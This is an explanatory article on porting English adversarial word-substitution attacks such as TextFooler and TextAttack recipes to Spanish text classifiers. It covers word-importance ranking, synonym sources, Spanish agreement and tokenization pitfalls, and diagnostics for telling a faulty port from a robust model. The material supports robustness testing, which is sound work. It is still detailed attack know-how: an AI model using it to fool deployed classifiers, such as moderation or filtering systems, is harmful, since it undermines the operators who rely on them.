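# Do adversarial text attacks built for English work on Spanish?

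## How adversarial text attacks work, and what is different about Spanish

An adversarial attack on text makes small changes to a text so that a language model gives a wrong answer about it, although the right answer has not changed. The altered text is called an adversarial example, and the model under attack is called the victim model. For example, a film review classifier might correctly label "The plot is thin and the acting is poor" as negative, but label it positive when "poor" is replaced with "lousy", although any English speaker can tell that the review is still unfavourable.

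Researchers have designed and tested most of these attacks on English. Lent (2025), in *Beyond Weaponization*, calls research on the security of language models "overwhelmingly English-centric". Whether an English attack would work on a Spanish classifier depends on which parts of the attack rely on English.

Attacks on image classifiers can hide in noise that no viewer notices. Text gives no such cover, because a reader can see every changed word. For this reason Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ask for more than a wrong label: people should still give the altered text its original label, should think that it means the same as before, and should find it natural and grammatical. Their formal definition is looser. For a model $F$, an original text $X$ and an altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$, it requires

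$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. A program computes the score, so a text can meet both conditions and still read badly, or even deserve a different label. A valid adversarial example is one that people judge to be grammatical and to keep its original label.

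### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a software library that assembles attacks from four interchangeable parts.

The goal defines success. For a classifier it is usually untargeted, which means that any label except the original one will do:

$$\arg\max F(x_{\text{adv}}) \neq \text{original class}$$

A targeted goal requires one particular wrong label instead. The transformation is the rule that generates changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two neighbouring letters. The constraints then filter out bad changes. A constraint might cap the share of words that the attack may change, or require a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word. It might also run a grammar checker, or compare the original and altered sentences using a model that turns each into a vector.

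The last part is the search, which decides which changes to try and in what order. It has to be selective because a sentence of $m$ words with $k$ possible replacements for each word has $k^m$ altered versions. Ten words with five replacements each already give almost ten million. A common shortcut is to rank the words by importance and work down the list. TextFooler, the English word-substitution attack that Jin and colleagues built, ranks words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. If the classifier in the invented case gives "negative" a score of 0.90, and 0.55 when "poor" is deleted, then "poor" has an importance of 0.35 and is a good word to replace first.

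This ranking needs only the labels and confidence scores that the model returns. Attacks that rely only on these outputs are called black-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which measure how the score would respond to a small change at each point of the input. Jin and colleagues remark that gradients make it trivial to pick the important words. Gradients can also guide the choice of replacement, as in HotFlip, an older attack that Morris and colleagues include in their survey of methods. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) note in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* that real-world attacks are usually black-box because outsiders seldom have the parameters.

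The goal and the search work from the model's output, so they should carry over to Spanish with little change. Transformations and constraints are harder to carry over because they rely on synonym lists, taggers and grammar checkers made for a particular language. Attacks on multilingual models can also need a constraint that keeps the text in its original language, which is unnecessary when everything is in English. *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a white-box attack with a component for this purpose. Trained without that component, the attack replaced the German word "hilft" ("helps") with the Spanish "ayuda". The swap may well change the classifier's answer, but a German reader would notice it.

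### Success rate and perturbation rate

Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors}}{\text{texts that the model first classified correctly}}$$

$$\text{perturbation rate} = \frac{\text{words that the attack changed}}{\text{words in the text}}$$

TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives a worked example. A model classifies 200 texts and gets 43 wrong before the attack. The attack runs on the remaining 157 and succeeds on 128, so its success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%. The model still classifies 29 of the 200 texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 14.5%. The success rate excludes the 43 earlier errors because the attack did not cause them. Lent and Alajmi et al. apply the same rule.

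On average, the attack changed 15.5% of the words. It is unclear which texts this figure covers, because the page describes it as an average over "157 successful attacks" but counts only 128 successes. Replacing "poor" in the nine-word review above gives a perturbation rate of 1/9, or about 11%.

Not every study reports these two numbers in this form. Jin and colleagues give accuracy before and after the attack. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of the classifier BERT from 86.0% to 11.5%, which works out to a success rate of about 87%, with 16.7% of the words changed. Alajmi and colleagues report a "perturbation rate", but they compute it from the number of single-character edits between the original and altered texts. Rates based on words and rates based on characters can't be compared directly, which matters a good deal for Spanish. Removing the accent from "está" in "La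 película está bien hecha" ("The film is well made") changes one word in five, or 20%, but only one character in 27, or about 4%.

### Transferring the method or transferring the example

An attack can "transfer" to Spanish in two largely unrelated senses. Method transfer means that a procedure designed for English also works on Spanish text, producing new adversarial examples in Spanish. Lent tests method transfer by adapting TextFooler to as many as 70 languages. Example transfer means that an adversarial text created in English still fools the model after translation into Spanish. Translation can easily erase the change that fooled the English classifier. For example, a translator might render both "the acting is poor" and "the acting is lousy" as "la actuación es mala".

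Method transfer is the main question, because it determines whether the many existing English attacks threaten Spanish systems and whether they are useful for testing those systems. The question is hard to settle because when an attack fails on Spanish, the model may be robust or the attack may be badly adapted, and the success rate alone can't show which.

Lent's results show how much the choice of attack can affect the success rate. Besides TextFooler, Lent ran a cruder attack that machine-translates a text into Zulu and back, with the aim of damaging it enough to confuse the classifier. On one topic-classification dataset, the adapted TextFooler succeeded against the multilingual model mBERT 45% of the time on average across seven well-resourced languages. The round trip through Zulu succeeded 14% of the time on the same models, so testing with that attack alone would have made mBERT look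 fairly safe.

A high success rate can also mislead unless the altered sentences are checked for validity. TextAttack's documentation warns against comparing ready-made attacks directly, since one may do better merely because its constraints are looser. An attack that ignores Spanish grammar has more replacements to choose from than one that respects it, so it may succeed more often while producing sentences that no Spanish speaker would write.

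### The Spanish grammar that an attack has to respect

Spanish words change their form more than English words do, and the form of one word often depends on another.

Every Spanish noun is either masculine or feminine. "Película" ("film") is feminine, while "filme", which means the same, is masculine. A noun's ending is not a reliable guide to its gender. "Mano" ("hand") ends in -o, like many masculine nouns, but is feminine. Articles and adjectives must match the noun in gender and number (agreement), so replacing "película" with "filme" turns "La película es aburrida" ("The film is boring") into "El filme es aburrido". That changes three of the four words, whereas replacing "film" with "movie" in the English sentence changes only one. An attack that changes only the Spanish noun produces "La filme es aburrida", which any speaker immediately notices is wrong.

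Synonym lists make this worse because they usually give the lemma, the dictionary form of a word. The lemma of "aburridas" is "aburrido". An attack that takes a lemma from a list must then change it to the form the sentence requires, a step called reinflection.

Spanish verb endings identify the subject: "recomiendo" is "I recommend", "recomiendas" is "you recommend" and "recomendamos" is "we recommend". Spanish speakers therefore normally leave out the subject pronoun, and "Recomiendo la película" ("I recommend the film") is a complete sentence. An English verb in the wrong form usually looks like a mistake ("I recommends"), but a Spanish one may produce a correct sentence with a different meaning. For example, "Recomienda la película" means either "he or she recommends the film" or, as a command, "recommend the film". A grammar checker would accept it, although it no longer expresses the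 reviewer's own opinion.

Spanish object pronouns attach to some verb forms, so "di" ("say") and "lo" ("it") are written as one word, "dilo". These pronouns also agree in gender with the noun they refer to. If "la película" ("the film") is replaced with its synonym "el filme", "verla" ("to see it") has to become "verlo". Replacing a noun can therefore leave the wrong pronoun attached to a verb several words later, or in the next sentence.

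A single written accent in Spanish can change both the subject and the tense of a verb. "Hablo" means "I speak", while "habló" means "he or she spoke". In a word like "película", the accent doesn't distinguish it from another word, so removing it only creates a misspelling. An attack on accents can therefore produce what looks like a typing slip or change the meaning of the text.

### Subword tokens

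Language models process text as subword tokens, pieces of text that are chosen by their frequency in a large collection of text. These pieces don't always match the meaningful parts of a word. *Morphological evaluation of subwords vocabulary used by BETO language model* (García-Sierra, Fernández-Pampillón Cesteros and Ortega-Martín, 2024) examined this in BETO, a Spanish model. The verb form "duerman" ("they sleep", in the subjunctive) consists of the stem "duerm", the vowel "a", which marks the mood, and "n", which marks the plural subject. BETO has no token "duerm", so it cuts the word into "duerma" and "n". In a test set of about 1,400 Spanish words, BETO's cuts matched the meaningful parts exactly for only 14.5%.

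Tokenizers can also split similar words differently. *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement* (2024) reports that BETO splits the plural "naranjas" ("oranges") into "naranja" and "s", but "neuronas" ("neurons") into "neuro" and "nas". Of the 1,135 plural nouns in that study that BETO split, it split 627 in the wrong place.

An attacker's change that looks tiny on the page may therefore greatly alter the model's input. BETO splits "néctar" into "n", "éc" and "tar". Without the accent, the word no longer contains "éc", so the model receives a different sequence of tokens. The study of plurals found that BETO handled number agreement about equally well however its tokenizer split the words, and García-Sierra and colleagues leave open how much the quality of the splits affects a model's performance. These findings do not establish that poor splits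 make Spanish models fragile.

### The kinds of victim model

Most of the models relevant here are encoders, which turn text into vectors. Researchers then train an encoder further on labelled examples so that it can classify reviews, news or other texts. BETO is the best-known encoder for Spanish alone. Cañete, Chaperon and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Spanish Pre-trained BERT Model and Evaluation Data*. They trained it on about 3 billion words of Spanish, and it has 110 million parameters and a vocabulary of some 31,000 subword tokens. *MarIA* (2021) introduced a larger family of Spanish models, trained on 135 billion words that the National Library of Spain had collected from the web.

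Multilingual encoders learn many languages at once. The most common are mBERT and XLM-R, which each cover about a hundred languages. *Lessons learned from the evaluation of Spanish Language Models* (2022) puts mBERT's vocabulary at 110,000 tokens, more than three times BETO's, but all of mBERT's languages share those tokens. Neither multilingual nor Spanish-only encoders are always more accurate. On a Spanish test of whether one sentence follows from another, Cañete and colleagues report accuracy of 82.0% for BETO, 78.5% for mBERT, and 85.6% for a large version of XLM-R that had also learned from training data in other languages.

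Some recent models fall between multilingual and Spanish-only. In *MrBERT*, Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues (2026) adapted a 35-language model on a mixture of half English and half Spanish text to produce MrBERT-es, which specializes in Spanish. In their comparison, the base version of XLM-R scored only 21.9% on one Spanish classification task where every other model scored above 86%. The researchers attribute this to instability, and it does look more like failed training than a lack of Spanish knowledge. We would learn nothing useful from attacking such a classifier, so its accuracy before the attack is the first thing to check.

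The choice of victim model can matter as much as the choice of attack. When Alajmi and colleagues inserted vowel marks into Arabic tweets, the Arabic model AraBERT fell from 94% accuracy to 2%, while the multilingual XLM-T, which also started at 94%, fell only to 65%. This single experiment doesn't show which kind of model would be more robust in Spanish, but it does show that a result for one model can be a poor guide to another.

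Generative models write text one token at a time. The MarIA family includes two, built on the GPT-2 design. A researcher can train such a model as a classifier, as Lent did with a set of small single-language models, or prompt it for a label. Prompting makes it harder to use black-box attacks that rank words by their effect on the model's confidence, because the reply may contain a label but no score. Attacks can also require many queries. TextFooler averaged 166 queries to BERT for a 20-word film review and 4,403 for an 885-word news article. At that rate, attacking a thousand news articles takes more than four million queries, which is cheap on a small encoder but expensive on a large model with a fee per query.

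## Running an English word-substitution attack on Spanish text

TextFooler is a natural attack to try first on Spanish because its design is simple and many studies use it as a baseline. We can see where it uses English tools by following one Spanish sentence through the attack: "La trama es floja y la actuación es pobre" ("The plot is weak and the acting is poor").

### TextFooler step by step

As in the earlier example with "poor", the attack begins by ranking the words. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the score that the model gives to the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w}$ be the same text without the word $w$. If the model still answers $Y$ after the deletion, the importance of $w$ is the drop in that score:

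$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If the deletion changes the answer to another label $\bar{Y}$, the rise in the new label's score counts as well:

$$I_w = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big)$$

Suppose a classifier scores the Spanish sentence 0.90 negative and 0.10 positive. Removing "pobre" lowers the negative score to 0.40 and raises the positive score to 0.60, which flips the answer. The importance of "pobre" is the sum of the two changes, 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. The extra term pushes words whose removal flips the answer to the top of the list.

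Ranking words by importance doesn't depend on English, but a port still has to implement it correctly. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the ranked attack. A port with a faulty ranking would make a model look far more robust than it is. The ranking could fail if the software around the model returned only labels, not scores, because every word whose deletion left the label unchanged would then have an importance of zero.

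TextFooler next excludes stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", from replacement. It uses English lists from the language-processing libraries NLTK and spaCy. Jin and colleagues consider this step important for keeping the grammar intact. An English list doesn't contain "la" or "es", so both would stay open to replacement in the Spanish sentence. It does contain "he", which is a pronoun in English but a verb in Spanish ("he visto", "I have seen").

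For each remaining word, starting with the most important, TextFooler looks for replacements using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use words. It takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Jin and colleagues chose both numbers by trial. More neighbours or a lower threshold would give more varied candidates, but their meanings would be further from the original.

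The attack's vectors are English and were trained to place synonyms close together. Ordinary vectors also group words that appear in similar contexts, including opposites such as "bueno" ("good") and "malo" ("bad"). The 0.7 threshold suits the attack's vectors, but with a set of Spanish vectors it might admit only a couple of neighbours or hundreds of them. A sensible new threshold would give Spanish words about as many acceptable candidates as English words get.

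A filter then removes candidates that aren't the same part of speech as the original word. Suppose the Spanish vectors give "mediocre", "malo" and "pobreza" ("poverty") as candidates for "pobre". With a Spanish tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, the filter would reject "pobreza" because it is a noun. Both adjectives would pass, although "actuación" is feminine and requires "mala". "Mediocre" fits only because it has the same form for both genders. Spanish therefore needs a stricter filter than English, although the English filter also lets errors through, such as changing "faces are" to "face are" in one of the paper's examples.

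TextFooler next checks the whole sentence. It uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, to measure how similar the altered text is to the text before the change, and discards candidates that score too low. The paper's pseudocode compares each candidate with the text as altered so far, but its description compares it with the original. Comparing with the original is safer for a Spanish port, since several small shifts in meaning can add up to a large one.

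The model then scores the remaining versions. If any of them changes the model's answer, the attack returns the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, the attack keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word. If no replacement lowers the score, it leaves the word unchanged. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the answer.

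TextFooler's output is imperfect even in English. Native speakers rated the grammar of its altered film reviews at 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. Some of the mistakes come from words with several meanings. For example, TextFooler changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". A Spanish port can make some mistakes too, but its output should be nearly as grammatical as TextFooler's English output.

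### Leaving the English parts in place

The easiest mistake is to run the English attack on Spanish text without adapting it. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API* lists TextFooler among its ready-made attacks, or recipes, which a user can run with a single command. Someone could run that command on a Spanish classifier and a set of Spanish reviews. The ranking would work, but the attack would then look up Spanish words in English vectors, where most of them would be missing. It would have few substitutions to try, so the model would appear to have withstood the attack.

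The attack would find substitutes for some Spanish words only because they are spelled like unrelated English words. "Red" means "network" in Spanish, so "La red es lenta" ("The network is slow") might become "La crimson es lenta". The preposition "sin" ("without") might become "transgression". An English tagger and an English sentence encoder would catch these errors only haphazardly, because neither handles Spanish well. The likely result is a low success rate, with some nonsense even among the successes.

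### Lent's multilingual version

Lent replaced the English word vectors with fastText vectors, which cover 157 languages, including all 70 in the study. Because fastText was not trained to find synonyms, Lent lowered the similarity threshold to 0.6 but kept the limit of 50 neighbours. Lent also removed the stop-word list, part-of-speech filter and sentence encoder. Without an encoder, the attack can't measure which successful text is closest to the original, so it keeps the first one that flips the answer.

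The table compares the two attacks and gives a Spanish option for each step.

| Step | TextFooler for English | Lent's version | Option for Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank words by deleting them | Scores from the model | Same | Same |
| Skip stop words | English lists from NLTK and spaCy | None | NLTK's Spanish list |
| Find candidates | English vectors trained on synonyms; 50 neighbours, similarity of at least 0.7 | fastText vectors; 50 neighbours, similarity of at least 0.6 | Spanish vectors or a Spanish synonym database, with a newly chosen threshold |
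| Check part of speech | spaCy's English tagger | None | spaCy's Spanish tagger, plus a check on gender and number |
| Compare whole sentences | Universal Sentence Encoder | None | A multilingual sentence encoder that covers Spanish |
| Test candidates on the model | Scores from the model | Same | Same |
| Choose among successful texts | The closest to the original | The first one found | The closest to the original |

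Lent dropped these tools because many of the 70 languages lack them. Trankit, a multilingual language-processing toolkit, offered taggers for only 45, and most of the languages had no stop-word list or sentence encoder. The decision makes sense for a comparison on that scale, because if French had a tagger and Amharic did not, the two languages would face different attacks.

Spanish has all three tools, and Lent places it in the best-resourced group of languages. The adaptation is therefore looser than it needs to be for Spanish, and anyone studying only Spanish should restore the filters.

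Most of this looseness probably raises the success rate. Jin and colleagues measured part of the effect in English by removing only the sentence-similarity check. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews then fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, which works out to a success rate of about 93% instead of 87%. The replacements also got worse. In a comment on animated faces, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was in place and with "diction" when it was removed.

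Without a stop-word list, the attack could reverse the meaning of a Spanish sentence, which is worse than making it clumsy. If fastText places "con" ("with") close enough to "sin" ("without"), nothing in Lent's version prevents the attack from changing "una película sin defectos" ("a film without flaws") to "una película con defectos" ("a film with flaws"). A classifier that changed its answer from positive to negative would be right, but the attack would count this as a success. NLTK's Spanish stop-word list contains both "sin" and "no", so a port that uses it would leave these words unchanged.

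Keeping the first successful text affects quality but not the success rate, because the attack has already changed the model's answer by then. Using fastText could raise or lower the success rate. It builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so the 50 neighbours of "aburrida" may include "aburrido", "aburridas" and various misspellings. These take places that real synonyms could have filled, although some of them might also change the model's answer.

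Lent acknowledges that the attack lowers text quality and had people check 80 altered texts in eight languages. They judged 36% of the texts both fluent and grammatical. Spanish was not among the languages, so we don't know how people would have judged the Spanish texts.

### TextAttack's Spanish recipe

TextAttack, the library that Morris and colleagues presented, now also includes a ready-made attack for Spanish. The documentation's index lists it with similar recipes for French and Chinese, but it is missing from the numbered list of attacks for classifiers.

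Like TextFooler, the recipe ranks words by importance and replaces them one at a time, but its replacements come from three different sources, according to TextAttack's published source code. One component takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words into sets with a shared meaning. Another swaps place names, and the third swaps personal names. The only constraints are that the attack may not change the same word twice or change Spanish stop words. It has no part-of-speech filter, no sentence comparison, and no limit on how many words it may change.

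The recipe may not run at all. As of August 2026, its source code passes the language code "esp" to all three components. The personal-name component accepts both "esp" and "spanish", but the WordNet component checks the code against NLTK's list of available languages. In the April 2024 version of TextAttack's *Word Swap by swapping synonyms in WordNet*, any code missing from that list caused an error. The full list in NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* has 32 entries, which include "spa" for Spanish but not "esp". The recipe should therefore stop with an error while the software is assembling it, before it reads any text.

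Replacing "esp" with "spa" might not be enough. NLTK loads languages other than English only when a program first needs them, so its language list starts with only "eng". The WordNet component downloads the multilingual data but checks this list before looking up any words, so it could reject "spa" too. NLTK's `add_omw()` function adds the other languages to the list, and calling it before building the attack should solve this part of the problem.

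The correction should apply only to the WordNet component. If a user changed the code to "spa" everywhere, the personal-name component would not recognise it and would, without warning, use its default name lists instead of the Spanish ones.

These conclusions come from reading the source code, and no documented test run confirms them. The WordNet component may have changed since April 2024, and other versions of NLTK may load languages differently. TextAttack's *Releases* shows that the library's multilingual code was merged in version 0.3.2 and lists no fix to the Spanish recipe through version 0.3.10. No bug report about the language code has been found either. Anyone with the library installed can check their own version by trying to build the recipe.

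A repaired recipe would still have trouble finding synonyms. NLTK reduces an English word to its lemma before looking it up, so "films" leads to the entry for "film". For other languages, it searches for the word exactly as written. "Película" may have an entry, but "películas" returns nothing unless the Spanish data include the plural. The same applies to "aburridas" and to most conjugated verbs. In "Las películas son aburridas" ("The films are boring"), "las" and "son" are stop words, so the attack might not find any word to change.

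When the TextAttack component does find synonyms, it mixes those for different senses of a word. The NLTK guide uses the example of "coche", which usually means "car" but can also mean a railway carriage. NLTK keeps the synonyms for each sense separate. The TextAttack component combines them and drops multi-word phrases, which leaves eight candidates. "Auto" would be a fair replacement in "El coche es rojo" ("The car is red"), but "vagón" turns the car into a railway carriage, and "máquina" ("machine") is feminine, so "El máquina es rojo" is ungrammatical. Neither of the recipe's two constraints would reject the sentences with "vagón" or "máquina".

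The personal-name component picks three replacements at random for each name, so two runs can give different results. It always replaces a name that stands alone with a first name, even if the original was a surname. It also ignores gender, so "Penélope está espléndida" ("Penélope is splendid") could become "Antonio está espléndida", with a feminine adjective describing a man. Changing a name shouldn't affect whether a review is favourable, but it could change the correct answer in a task that depends on who did something.

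The repaired recipe could succeed too rarely, because it misses most inflected words, or too easily, because it accepts almost any substitute it finds. The two errors could also offset each other and produce a plausible success rate. Building a Spanish TextFooler from separate parts is better. Since version 0.2.15, TextAttack has let users supply their own word vectors, which can replace the English ones in the original attack.

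### Telling a broken port from a robust model

An English attack ported to Spanish can run without an error yet find almost nothing to change, which can make the model look robust. A tester who records what happens during the attack can usually tell this failure from real robustness.

The number of candidates per word is the most direct sign of a fault, and counting them after every filter helps to locate it. If most content words have no candidates at the start, the vectors or the synonym database probably lack those forms. If the candidates disappear at the part-of-speech filter, the tagger may be for the wrong language. A sudden loss at the sentence comparison suggests an unsuitable encoder or a threshold that is too strict.

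Texts on which the attack tried no replacement deserve a separate count. The usual success rate treats them as failed attacks, but they reveal nothing about the model's resistance. If "tried" means that the attack tested at least one replacement on the model, the success rate splits into two factors:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{texts tried}}{\text{texts first classified correctly}} \times \frac{\text{texts flipped}}{\text{texts tried}}$$

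Suppose a model correctly classifies 200 Spanish reviews, and the attack finds a substitution to try in only 60 of them and flips 45. The success rate is 22.5% overall (45 of 200), but 75% among the reviews where the attack had something to try (45 of 60). The 75% figure can't replace the overall rate, since those 60 reviews may be unusually long or easy to attack, but it shows that the low overall rate is due more to how the attack was ported to Spanish than to the model's robustness.

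A low query count is a similar warning sign and is often easier to obtain. TextFooler needs one query for the original text and one for each deleted word, so ranking the words in a 20-word review takes about 21 queries before the attack tries any replacements. Jin and colleagues report an average of 166 queries for English reviews of that length, which leaves about 145 for testing replacements. A Spanish port that averages 25 queries on texts of the same length has only about four left for replacements, so it has hardly attacked the model. Across their English experiments, the total was roughly two to eight queries per word, with lower ratios for longer texts.

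These figures are only a rough guide for other software. TextAttack fixed an undercount of queries in version 0.2.15, and version 0.3.7 reduced the number of queries the search uses when constraints rule out some words in advance. The English and Spanish attacks should therefore run on the same version.

A low query count also needs to be read together with the success rate, because an attack stops once it succeeds. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check, the average on short film reviews fell to 131 queries and the attack succeeded more often. A low query count points to a broken port if the attack rarely succeeds, and to a fragile model or loose constraints if it often does. If the attack rarely succeeds even after trying many replacements, the model may really be robust, provided the replacements were good.

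A tester can also check the port on cases where it should succeed. They can run the code on English first, confirm that the results come close to the published ones, and then replace the English components with Spanish ones, one at a time. They can also attack a simple Spanish classifier. In English, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a small neural network without pretraining from 78.0% to 2.8% on short film reviews. If the Spanish port can barely fool a comparable model, a fault in the port is the more likely explanation. A Spanish speaker can also take texts on which the attack failed and replace a few important words by hand. If ordinary synonyms that the port never proposed change the model's prediction, the port has missed usable replacements.

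## Finding Spanish replacement words

An attack ported to Spanish misses more or fewer usable replacements depending mainly on where its candidates come from. Word-substitution attacks take candidates from WordNet, word vectors, masked language models or generative language models. All four can supply Spanish words, but they fail in different ways. WordNet often has no synonym, or has one for the wrong sense, while vectors and masked models readily produce words that reverse the meaning.

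### WordNet

WordNet groups synonyms into sets called synsets. An attack finds every synset that contains the original word and tries the other members as replacements.

NLTK's Spanish data come from the Open Multilingual Wordnet, which attaches words from other languages to the synsets of the English WordNet. The Spanish words come from the Multilingual Central Repository, a database that covers several languages of Spain. The Spanish part has about 38,500 synsets and 37,000 words, compared with about 117,700 synsets and 150,000 words in English, so an attack on Spanish can draw on about a third of the meanings and a quarter of the words. These counts differ a little between editions. A tester can count the Spanish words in an installed copy with NLTK's function `all_lemma_names(lang="spa")`.

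Inflection makes the shortage worse. NLTK reduces English words to their dictionary forms when looking them up, even irregular ones such as "abaci", but it needs an exact match for Spanish words. A search for "coches" ("cars") may therefore return nothing. Accents must match too, so a search for "automovil", a common informal spelling of "automóvil", would also fail. The remedy is to reduce Spanish words to their dictionary forms with a lemmatizer before the look-up. The attack then has to reinflect any replacements it finds.

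Adjectives carry much of the opinion in a review, but a Spanish search can miss some of them. WordNet labels an adjective "s" if it is grouped around a more central adjective, and "a" otherwise. In NLTK, searching for English adjectives with the code "a" returns both kinds. The Spanish look-up matches the code exactly, so the same search leaves out every synset labelled "s". A port that restricts its search by part of speech should include both codes.

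Restricting synonyms by part of speech keeps the attack from mixing the meanings of words like "bajo", which can be an adjective meaning "short" or a noun meaning "bass". However, it can't separate two senses of the same noun, as NLTK's example of "coche" shows.

### The candidates for "coche"

NLTK returns eight single-word candidates for "coche", six for the sense "car" and two for the sense "railway vehicle".

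| Candidate | Sense in NLTK | How Spanish speakers use it |
|---|---|---|
| automóvil | Car | Understood everywhere, slightly formal |
| auto | Car | The everyday word in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, among others |
| carro | Car | The everyday word in Colombia, Venezuela and much of Central America; usually a cart in Spain |
| turismo | Car | A passenger car in Spanish traffic rules, but more often "tourism" |
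| vehículo | Car | Understood everywhere, but also covers lorries and motorcycles |
| máquina | Car | A colloquial word for a car in Cuba; normally "machine" |
| automotor | Railway vehicle | A self-propelled railcar in Spain; a motor vehicle in Argentine legal language |
| vagón | Railway vehicle | A railway carriage |

Of the listed replacements for "coche" in "El coche es rojo" ("The car is red"), only "automóvil" keeps the meaning throughout the Spanish-speaking world. "El carro es rojo" is natural in Bogotá, but a reader in Madrid may picture a red cart. The list has no regional labels, so a tester has to decide which variety of Spanish the texts are in and recruit judges who speak it.

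Regional words also make a successful attack harder to interpret. A classifier trained on reviews from Spain might misclassify a review containing "carro" because the word rarely means "car" in its training data. This weakness in handling Colombian Spanish would matter if the system has Colombian users, but it wouldn't show that the classifier is easily fooled by synonyms in general.

A Spanish word can have more candidates than its English equivalent, despite the smaller Spanish coverage. English "car" has five groups of synonyms in NLTK, which provide six single-word candidates: "auto", "automobile", "machine", "motorcar", "railcar" and "gondola". "Coche" has eight. The smaller coverage will mostly affect Spanish words that have no entry at all.

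Attack software also differs in how it treats phrases. OpenAttack, another library of text attacks, has an English WordNet component that keeps only the first word of each phrase. This turns "railway car" into "railway" and "cable car" into "cable", neither of which can replace "car". This method would work better for Spanish nouns, because the main noun normally comes first, so "vagón de pasajeros" ("passenger carriage") would become "vagón". It would still fail on many verb phrases. "Echar de menos" means "to miss" someone, but "echar" alone usually means "to throw". TextAttack drops phrases altogether, which is safer.

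### Word vectors

Word vectors cover far more words than WordNet, including inflected forms, slang and misspellings. But ordinary vectors place opposites close together, because words like "buena" ("good") and "mala" ("bad") appear in the same contexts, such as "una película muy ___" ("a very ___ film").

The fastText vectors that Lent used add a second source of false neighbours because they also reflect spelling. They use overlapping pieces of each word, five characters long in the published Spanish set, which brings the vectors for forms of the same lemma closer together. With a marker at each end, "aburrida" ("boring", feminine) contains six such pieces. The masculine "aburrido" shares four of them, while "pesada", which can also mean "boring", shares none.

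Spelling can also give opposites similar vectors, because Spanish forms many opposites by adding a prefix. Six of the seven pieces in "agradable" ("pleasant") also appear in "desagradable" ("unpleasant"). English has the same problem with "pleasant" and "unpleasant", but TextFooler uses English vectors designed to correct it.

The correction is a method called counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016. It takes existing vectors and adjusts them using lists of synonyms and antonyms. Let $d$ be the distance between two vectors, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity, and let a prime mark an adjusted vector. Counter-fitting minimises

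$$k_1 \sum_{(u,w) \in A} \max\big(0,\, 1 - d(u', w')\big) + k_2 \sum_{(u,w) \in S} d(u', w') + k_3 \sum_{(u,w) \in N} \max\big(0,\, d(u', w') - d(u, w)\big)$$

where $A$ contains the antonym pairs, $S$ the synonym pairs and $N$ the pairs that were close neighbours to begin with. The weights $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ set the balance between the three sums. The antonym sum pushes opposites apart and the synonym sum pulls synonyms together. The last sum discourages neighbours from drifting apart, so that the vectors keep most of what they learned from text.

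Suppose "bueno" and "malo" start with a cosine similarity of 0.75. "Malo" would pass TextFooler's threshold of 0.7 as a replacement for "bueno". Their distance is 0.25, so the pair adds a penalty of 0.75 to the antonym sum. The penalty disappears only when their similarity falls to zero, by which point "malo" is no longer a candidate.

Nothing in this formula is specific to English, but Spanish needs longer lists. In English, the single pair "good" and "bad" covers both adjectives. "Bueno" and "malo" have four forms each, and an attack that ignores agreement could replace any form of one with any form of the other, so covering every combination takes 16 pairs. A list of lemmas alone would barely change the positions of "buenas" and "malas".

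NLTK can help produce the antonym list indirectly. It stores antonym links between English words, so looking up the antonym of a Spanish word normally returns nothing. A program can instead find the Spanish word's synset, follow the English antonym link, and collect the Spanish words in the opposite synset. For example, the link from "good" to "bad" should lead from "bueno" to "malo", provided the Spanish data list both words under those meanings.

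Mrkšić and colleagues extended the idea to several other languages in 2017 with a method called Attract-Repel, so it makes sense to look for a published Spanish set of vectors before building one. A tester who only has ordinary vectors can still reject any candidate on the antonym list. They can also request a few hundred neighbours instead of 50, reduce them to lemmas and keep one entry per lemma, so that "aburrido", "aburridos" and "aburridas" don't take up three places.

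### Masked language models

A masked language model learns by predicting hidden words in text. BETO and mBERT were both trained this way, so either can also propose replacements. For example, an attack hides "pobre" in "La actuación es pobre" ("The acting is poor") and takes the words to which the model assigns the highest probability in the gap.

This method uses the whole sentence, which is an advantage in Spanish. "La actuación" is feminine, so the model will tend to suggest feminine adjectives, and many candidates will already have the right ending. Context can also help with ambiguous words such as "coche", which can mean a car or a railway carriage. In "Aparqué el coche" ("I parked the car"), the model is unlikely to suggest words for a railway carriage.

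But a word can fit the gap and mean the opposite of the original. Once "pobre" is hidden, nothing in "La actuación es ___" shows whether the reviewer liked the acting, so the model may well rank "buena" above "mala". BERT-Attack, an English method from 2020, reduces this problem by leaving the original word visible so that it influences the model's predictions, although opposites can still appear among them.

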